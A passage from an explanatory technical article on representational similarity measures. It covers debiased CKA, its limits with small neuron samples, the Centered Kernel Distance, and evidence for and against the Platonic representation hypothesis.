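Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, so $\mathbf{1}^T\tilde{K}\mathbf{1}$ is the sum of all the entries of $\tilde{K}$. The first term multiplies the two tables entry by entry, as before. The other two terms handle the centring, which has to be done differently once the diagonal is removed. Debiased CKA uses this estimate in both the numerator and the denominator. It averages about 0 for unrelated representations and can fall slightly below it.

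The unbiased estimator of HSIC comes from work by Le Song and others. The July 2019 version of Kornblith and colleagues' paper mentions it briefly, but the appendix doesn't discuss debiasing. Murphy and colleagues credit the debiasing step to an updated version of that paper and used its code to compute both kinds of CKA.

In their 2020 paper, Nguyen and colleagues used an unbiased estimate of HSIC so that they could compute CKA in batches. Computing it all at once requires holding a layer's activations for the whole dataset in memory, which is hard for large networks. They computed HSIC on batches of 256 images, averaged the results over ten passes through the test set, and then normalized the averages to get CKA. With the ordinary estimate, the result would depend on the batch size. The unbiased estimate is an average over all groups of four different inputs, and every such group is equally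 likely to fall within a single batch, so the batch average converges to the value for the whole dataset as the number of passes grows.

### Random and shuffled controls

The bias is most harmful in comparisons with brain recordings, because experiments yield few inputs and many measurements. Murphy and colleagues compared two image classifiers with recordings of people looking at pictures of objects. Some recordings came from fMRI, which tracks blood flow in small volumes of the brain, and others came from MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. The fMRI comparison used 720 pictures, and the first visual area, V1, supplied 839 to 1,104 measurements per person.

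They ran every comparison with the real recordings, with the same recordings shuffled so that they no longer matched the pictures, and with random numbers. Ordinary CKA gave high scores for the random numbers. The real fMRI recordings scored only slightly higher than the shuffled ones, and the real MEG recordings scored no higher. Debiased CKA gave about 0 for both controls and for the real MEG recordings, and a small positive score for the real fMRI recordings. It also reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas best match a network's early layers and later areas best match its later layers.

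The random numbers scored higher than the shuffled recordings. Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA responds partly to a general structure that brain recordings share. There is a simpler explanation. If we average ordinary CKA over all possible shuffles of one representation, the result is exactly

$$\frac{\sqrt{\gamma_X\,\gamma_Y}}{n-1}$$

where $\gamma$ is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimension that appeared in Davari and colleagues' theorem. With 720 pictures and an effective dimension of 70 on each side, chance alone gives a score of about 0.1. Independent random numbers spread their variance over many dimensions, so they score high, while real recordings concentrate theirs and score lower. The score for shuffled data therefore depends on how each side spreads its variance and has nothing to do with what the two have in common.

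The same formula explains an odd result in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026), which compared a language model's representations of 1,024 captions with a vision model's representations of the matching pictures. Adding random noise to the language model's representations raised ordinary CKA, because noise spreads the variance over more dimensions. Under debiased CKA, noise lowered the score for matched captions and pictures and made little difference for shuffled ones.

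### What debiasing leaves in place

Debiasing corrects only for the number of inputs, so the outlier problem and the heavy weight on large components remain. Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith used the unbiased estimate for their CKA maps in both papers, and the blocks still appeared. In the earlier example of a copy that loses three of its four components, debiased CKA would still approach 0.985 as the number of inputs grew, because that is the true value of CKA.

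Researchers therefore have to deal with outliers separately. Wang and colleagues, for example, capped the largest activations and scaled every input's representation to length one before computing debiased CKA.

Debiased CKA can also come out too low. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, point out that it corrects for a limited sample of inputs but not for a limited sample of neurons. An electrode array records from a tiny fraction of a brain region. The denominator of CKA compares each set of recorded neurons with itself, so every neuron also meets itself. In a whole brain region these self-pairs would hardly matter, but among a few hundred neurons they make the denominator noticeably too large. The numerator compares neurons from two different brains and has no self-pairs. On average, the score therefore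 shrinks by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{q_X}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q_Y}\right)}}$$

where $q_X$ and $q_Y$ are the numbers of recorded neurons, and $\gamma_X$ and $\gamma_Y$ are now the effective dimensions of the full populations. If two populations match perfectly, each has an effective dimension of 300 and we record 200 neurons from each, debiased CKA comes out at about 0.40 instead of 1.

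Chun and colleagues correct this by leaving out the self-pairs of neurons as well as those of inputs. In simulations, their estimate stayed close to the true value even with few neurons. The correction matters less for artificial networks, where a researcher can usually measure every neuron in a layer.

### The Centered Kernel Distance

Even the corrected score is slightly biased, because CKA divides one estimate by the square root of the product of two others, and the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. In *Centered Kernel Distance* (November 2026), Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved that no unbiased estimator exists for CKA or for the squared Procrustes distance.

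They propose working with a quantity that avoids the division. The Centered Kernel Distance, or CKD, is the straight-line distance between the two centred tables, where CKA is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2 = \mathrm{HSIC}(X,X) + \mathrm{HSIC}(Y,Y) - 2\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Y)$$

Each table is first divided by its number of neurons. Since the formula only adds and subtracts, unbiased estimates of the three terms give an unbiased estimate of the whole. Xiong and colleagues also bound its variance. With $m$ inputs, $n_X$ and $n_Y$ neurons, and $\epsilon = 1/m + 1/n_X + 1/n_Y$, the variance is at most

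$$C\left(\mathrm{CKD}^2\,\epsilon + \epsilon^2\right)$$

With 100 inputs and 100 neurons on each side, $\epsilon$ is 0.03. Raising the number of inputs to 10,000 only lowers it to about 0.02, whereas doubling both the inputs and the neurons lowers it to 0.015. So they advise experimenters to use similar numbers of inputs and neurons. The rate doesn't depend on how complicated the inputs are, which helps when working with natural images. But the constant $C$ depends on the average fourth power of the neurons' activations for the most extreme input, so outliers can weaken this guarantee too.

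Because CKD avoids the division, it depends on scale. In the example with two dogs and a truck, network B's activations were three times as large as A's, so CKA is 1 but CKD isn't 0. Xiong and colleagues accept that this may be undesirable, and they don't claim that CKD is a better measure overall.

CKD has another advantage when a study involves more than two networks. It obeys the triangle inequality, which means that the direct distance between two points is never longer than the route through a third. The obvious distance based on CKA, 1 minus CKA, does not obey it. Suppose X has one principal component, Z has a different one at right angles to it, and Y has both in equal amounts. CKA is 0.71 between X and Y and between Y and Z, but 0 between X and Z. The direct distance from X to Z is then 1, while the route through Y is only 0.59. Methods that group networks by distance can go wrong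 on such numbers, an objection associated with a 2021 paper by Alex Williams and others. This is easily fixed by using the angle itself, $\arccos(\mathrm{CKA})$, which obeys the inequality.

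## What do similarity measures capture?

Removing bias brings a CKA score closer to its true value, but doesn't explain what that value means. The 2019 paper justified CKA by the changes it ignores, such as rotation. Later researchers have tried to connect the score to things people care about, such as the information a network holds or whether two models represent the world in the same way.

### Agreement between linear readouts

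The next layer of a network, or the next region of a brain, can only use information it can read from the activations it receives. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) showed that linear CKA measures how well the best linear readouts of two networks agree, averaged over many tasks.

A task here is a target $z$ with one number for each of the $n$ inputs, such as 1 for every animal and −1 for everything else. A linear readout is a weighted sum of the neurons, $Xw$. The best weights are those that maximise

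$$\frac{1}{n}z^TXw - \frac{1}{2}w^TGw$$

The first term grows as the readout matches the target, and the second is a penalty whose form depends on the matrix $G$. For CKA, $G$ is the identity matrix, so the penalty falls on large weights. The best weights are then $X^Tz/n$, which makes the readout $XX^Tz/n$. Doing the same for $Y$ and taking the dot product of the two readouts gives

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,z^T XX^T YY^T z$$

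Averaging the agreement between the two networks over random targets whose entries are uncorrelated and have variance 1 gives $\|Y^TX\|_F^2/n^2$. This is the numerator of CKA up to a constant factor, and normalising it by each network's agreement with itself gives CKA.

The same calculation gives CCA's mean squared correlation when $G$ is the covariance matrix of the neurons, so that the penalty falls on strong output instead of large weights. This offers another explanation of how CKA and CCA differ, because reading a low-variance component takes large weights, which only CKA's penalty discourages.

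The result gives CKA a clear meaning, but the average is over random targets, which give two pictures of dogs unrelated values. Hardly any useful task would do that. The average can also hide a task on which the networks differ completely. In the earlier example of a copy that loses three of its four components, CKA is 0.985, even though a target that follows one of the lost components can't be read from the copy at all. To compare networks on a particular task, one can put its target into the formula instead of averaging.

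Harvey and colleagues also proved that a small Procrustes distance guarantees a small average distance between the readouts. The reverse holds only for representations with a low effective dimension. This helps explain the one-way relationship between Procrustes and CKA that Cloos and colleagues found in practice.

### What the neurons are doing

Two populations of neurons can support the same readouts even when information is distributed differently among their neurons. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, demonstrated this with small networks that recognise handwritten digits. They added a term to the training objective that made neurons respond alike if they responded most strongly to the same digit. Neurons that had responded in a graded way to several digits became specialised for one, while accuracy stayed at about 98.5%.

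CKA was 0.976 for both the ordinary and the specialised networks, while a measure that compares the arrangement of neurons instead of inputs fell from 0.96 to 0.50. The networks also behaved somewhat differently on heavily blurred digits, where the ordinary ones averaged 31.8% accuracy and the specialised ones 28.2%.

CKA is designed to ignore rotations, and a rotation can turn a set of specialized neurons into neurons that each respond a little to everything, so CKA can miss the difference. Bertram and colleagues object to treating a high score between a model and a brain as evidence that the two work in the same way, though they don't claim that this insensitivity invalidates the measure. In recordings from the mouse retina and visual cortex, a random 5% of the neurons was enough to bring CKA with the full population close to its maximum, so a high score can't show what the other 95% do.

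The opposite failure is also possible. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, proved that irrelevant differences can dominate linear CKA between networks that compute the same function. Duplicated neurons are enough to cause this. Suppose two networks both use two uncorrelated features of equal variance. Network A has $N$ copies of the first feature and one of the second, while network B has one copy of the first and $N$ of the second. Each network can divide the outgoing weights among the copies, so the outputs are identical. The variances of the two components are $N$ and 1 in A but 1 and $N$ in B, which gives

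$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{2N}{N^2+1}$$

With ten copies CKA is about 0.20, and with a hundred it is 0.02.

Such networks are wasteful, and Yamins and Nayebi argue that efficient ones have much less freedom. They prove that if two networks solve a hard enough task without redundant neurons, and a linear map connects them at two neighbouring layers, then their individual neurons must also match, apart from scale. They suggest removing redundancy before computing CKA. Digit recognition is an easy task, so the specialised networks don't contradict their result. But nobody has shown that large trained networks, let alone brains, are free of redundancy in the sense the proof requires.

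Braun and colleagues' proof that linear networks can match in function but not in representation, or the reverse, has a similar exception. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights must use representations suited to the task. Neither robustness to noise in the inputs nor good performance on new data requires such representations.

### Testing measures against a known answer

If a score can fail in both directions, it would help to test measures on networks whose similarity is already known. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) built the *ReSi* benchmark for this purpose, with 24 measures, 14 network designs and seven datasets of images, text and graphs. Since nobody can observe the true similarity of two networks, they used two substitutes. First, they compared the networks' predictions, as Ding and colleagues did. Second, they trained groups of networks differently and required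 a measure to score pairs from the same group higher than pairs from different groups.

| Test | Source of the known answer | What a good measure should do |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Predictions | Give lower similarity when accuracy differs more |
| Individual outputs | Predictions | Give lower similarity when predictions differ more |
| Random labels | Training | Separate networks by the share of false labels they learned from |
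| Shortcuts | Training | Separate networks by how reliable a planted clue was in training |
| Augmentation | Training | Separate networks by how much the training images or texts were altered |
| Layer order | Design of the network | Give lower similarity to layers that lie further apart |

The tests reward different properties. In the first two, the networks differ only in their random seed, and a good measure has to detect the effects of that difference. In the next three, networks that differ only in their seed belong to the same group, so a good measure has to treat those differences as minor. A measure could do well on one kind of test and badly on the other without being wrong about either, so the result on the test closest to a researcher's own question is more informative than an overall winner.

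The last test also assumes that nearby layers are more similar than distant ones, which isn't always true. Shortcut connections can break this pattern, as in the checkerboard maps of small ResNets, so Klabunde and colleagues had to control for them before using layer order as a known answer.

### Which inputs to compare

All of these measures compare networks on a particular set of inputs. Ciernik, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, tested how much the choice of inputs matters. They computed linear CKA between every pair of 64 vision models on each of 23 image datasets. For any two datasets, they then checked whether the model pairs that scored high on one also scored high on the other.

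The rankings of model pairs by similarity mostly held across datasets. The correlation between datasets averaged 0.756, with a standard deviation of 0.124. The scores themselves varied more, especially for pairs with middling similarity. Results on medical images and photographs of aircraft agreed poorly with those on almost every other dataset. A ranking from one collection of everyday photographs is therefore fairly safe to apply to another, but the scores are not, and the ranking should not be extended to medical images.

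The training objective affected this consistency more than the model's design or size did. Relative similarities were most consistent for models trained on images without labels or captions. They were least consistent for models trained on labelled classes, particularly when the other model in the pair had learned from images with captions.

Ciernik and colleagues repeated the comparison using an RBF kernel with a bandwidth of 0.2, which emphasises near neighbours. The average scores for model pairs correlated strongly with those from linear CKA, and the trends were similar. Such a narrow kernel had done poorly in the layer-matching test, so the two kernels can give different results for layers and still give similar results across a large, varied collection of models.

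Models with high similarity did not always have similar accuracy. On datasets from a single domain, such as flowers, pairs of models with low CKA tended to have a large gap in accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of varied photographs, the relationship was weak, and many pairs of accurate models had low CKA, perhaps because such varied images let models recognise the same object in more than one way.

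Khaous and Wisniewski argue in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You* (2026) that researchers worry too much about the measure and too little about the inputs. They studied speech models using vowels, because phoneticians can measure from a recording how vowels should be arranged. Pretrained speech models matched this arrangement better than simple features of the sound spectrum, by 0.0545 on the scale of the neuroscientists' correlation-based measure. But two researchers who each picked five English vowel categories at random would report gaps that differ by 0.146 on average, more than twice the effect they were measuring. The number of categories made almost no difference.

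Changing the measure had less effect on the result. CKA and the correlation-based measure ranked 27 representations almost identically (rank correlation 0.969), although the correlation fell to 0.868 without the untrained networks and other controls.

The argument is convincing for small sets of categories but weaker elsewhere. With 14 vowel categories instead of five, the choice of categories still changed the gap, but it affected the ranking of models less than changing the measure did. Many uses of CKA involve thousands of separate images, where no single choice has so much influence, but the results from the 23 image datasets show that the kind of image still matters.

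### Do large models converge?

The most prominent dispute over what these scores show is about the Platonic representation hypothesis. In 2024, Huh and others proposed that as models become more capable, their representations converge on a shared model of reality, even if one learns from images and another from text. They found only a weak trend with CKA, so they relied mainly on neighbour overlap. For each of 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia, they found the ten nearest pictures in a vision model and the ten nearest captions in a language model. Neighbour overlap is the fraction of neighbours the two lists share, averaged over all pictures. For unrelated representations, it would be about 1%.

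In February 2026, *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* examined how much of the trend was due to chance. Ordinary CKA rises with a model's width, as the random controls in brain studies showed. Depth can also raise the reported score, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score, and deeper models provide more pairs to compare.

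The proposed remedy is to shuffle the inputs of one model, find the highest score again, and repeat this many times. If $\tau$ is the level that only about 5% of these scores exceed, the calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Across 204 pairs of vision and language models, calibration reduced the correlation between linear CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For the Procrustes distance, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. The study concluded that models converge on which inputs are close together but not on the overall geometry, and named this weaker claim the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

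Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied in October that the calibration itself can remove a trend. The chance level of CKA grows with a layer's effective dimension, so the layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold for the highest score. If a small model scores 0.30 with a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.30, their calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.14, which reverses their order. Neighbour overlap avoids this effect because its chance level is the same for every layer and model.

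The table covers four families of language models. Each number is the rank correlation between a model's size and its highest CKA with a vision model, averaged over vision models.

| Family | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers, either in the middle or at the end of the models, the calibrated trend kept its direction in all four families. They conclude that convergence in overall geometry remains an open question. That seems right, though their evidence has gaps too. Two of the families contain only three model sizes. Calibrating each pair of layers before taking the maximum also reversed the LLaMA-1 trend, contrary to their prediction.

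The original studies capped the largest activations before comparing models. When Shi and colleagues instead only scaled each input to length one, the BLOOMZ trend at the middle layer went from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. A trend that depends this much on a few extreme activations is weak evidence about convergence, whichever measure is used.

### The same neighbours at different distances

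CKA and neighbour overlap can disagree even without chance or outliers, because neighbour overlap uses only the order of the distances. Suppose three inputs lie on a line at positions 0, 1 and 3 in one representation. The distances are 1 between the first two, 2 between the last two, and 3 between the first and third. In the other representation, the inputs form a triangle with corresponding distances of 10, 11 and 12. The order of the distances is the same in both representations, so every input keeps the same nearest neighbour. Linear CKA is only 0.84, because a line and a nearly equilateral triangle are different shapes.

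The gap between neighbour overlap and CKA can be much larger with more inputs. For example, suppose one representation places 101 inputs on a line, and a second keeps the order of all the distances between them but makes those distances almost equal. Neighbour overlap is 1 for any number of neighbours, while CKA approaches $1/\sqrt{100}$, or 0.1, as the distances in the second representation become equal.

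In September 2026, You, Jang and colleagues argued in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that this distinction had been confused with the distinction between local and global structure. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two distinctions, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. The share of links that two trees have in common is a global score that ignores exact distances.

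Tree overlap survived calibration in all 204 pairs of models and generally rose with capability, like neighbour overlap. Both scores fell when You and colleagues also required the shared links to have similar lengths. When a 10% mismatch in length cut a link's weight by about 60%, neighbour overlap kept 39% of its value and tree overlap 35%. Stricter rules also flattened the trend with capability. So the models agree much better on which inputs belong together than on how far apart they are.

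The evidence for global agreement is weaker than it appears. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and Shi and colleagues found that these links made up about 88% of those the trees shared. The remaining links agreed more often than expected by chance, but this agreement showed no clear trend with size.

They also tested whether real vision and language models differ as in the triangle example, where the distances are stretched but keep their order. After a straight-line fit between the two models' squared distances, allowing any order-preserving curve explained only about another 0.1% of the disagreement. The models therefore also order many distances differently, and the example can't explain most of the difference between them.

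### How fine is the agreement?

Neighbour overlap also depends on the number of inputs to choose from. Among 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a car may be the only other vehicle. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the same 1,024 pictures but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With ten neighbours, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 as the collection grew to 15 million. In a large collection, the car's nearest neighbour may be another car in the same pose for the vision model, but a caption about the same make of car for the language model.

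The overlap stayed stable as the collection grew when the number of neighbours was kept at one for every hundred inputs. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the models share broad categories but not the finer arrangement within them. They also found that overlap rises as language models get stronger, but levels off for recent ones.

Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the fall to the change of scale, since the ten nearest neighbours out of millions lie much closer than the ten nearest out of a thousand. This doesn't remove the disagreement, because models of the same kind still share neighbours in a larger collection. In Shi and colleagues' own experiment, enlarging the collection from 256 to 16,384 pictures cut the overlap between vision and language models from 0.091 to 0.0085. The overlap between language models that differed only in their random seed barely changed.
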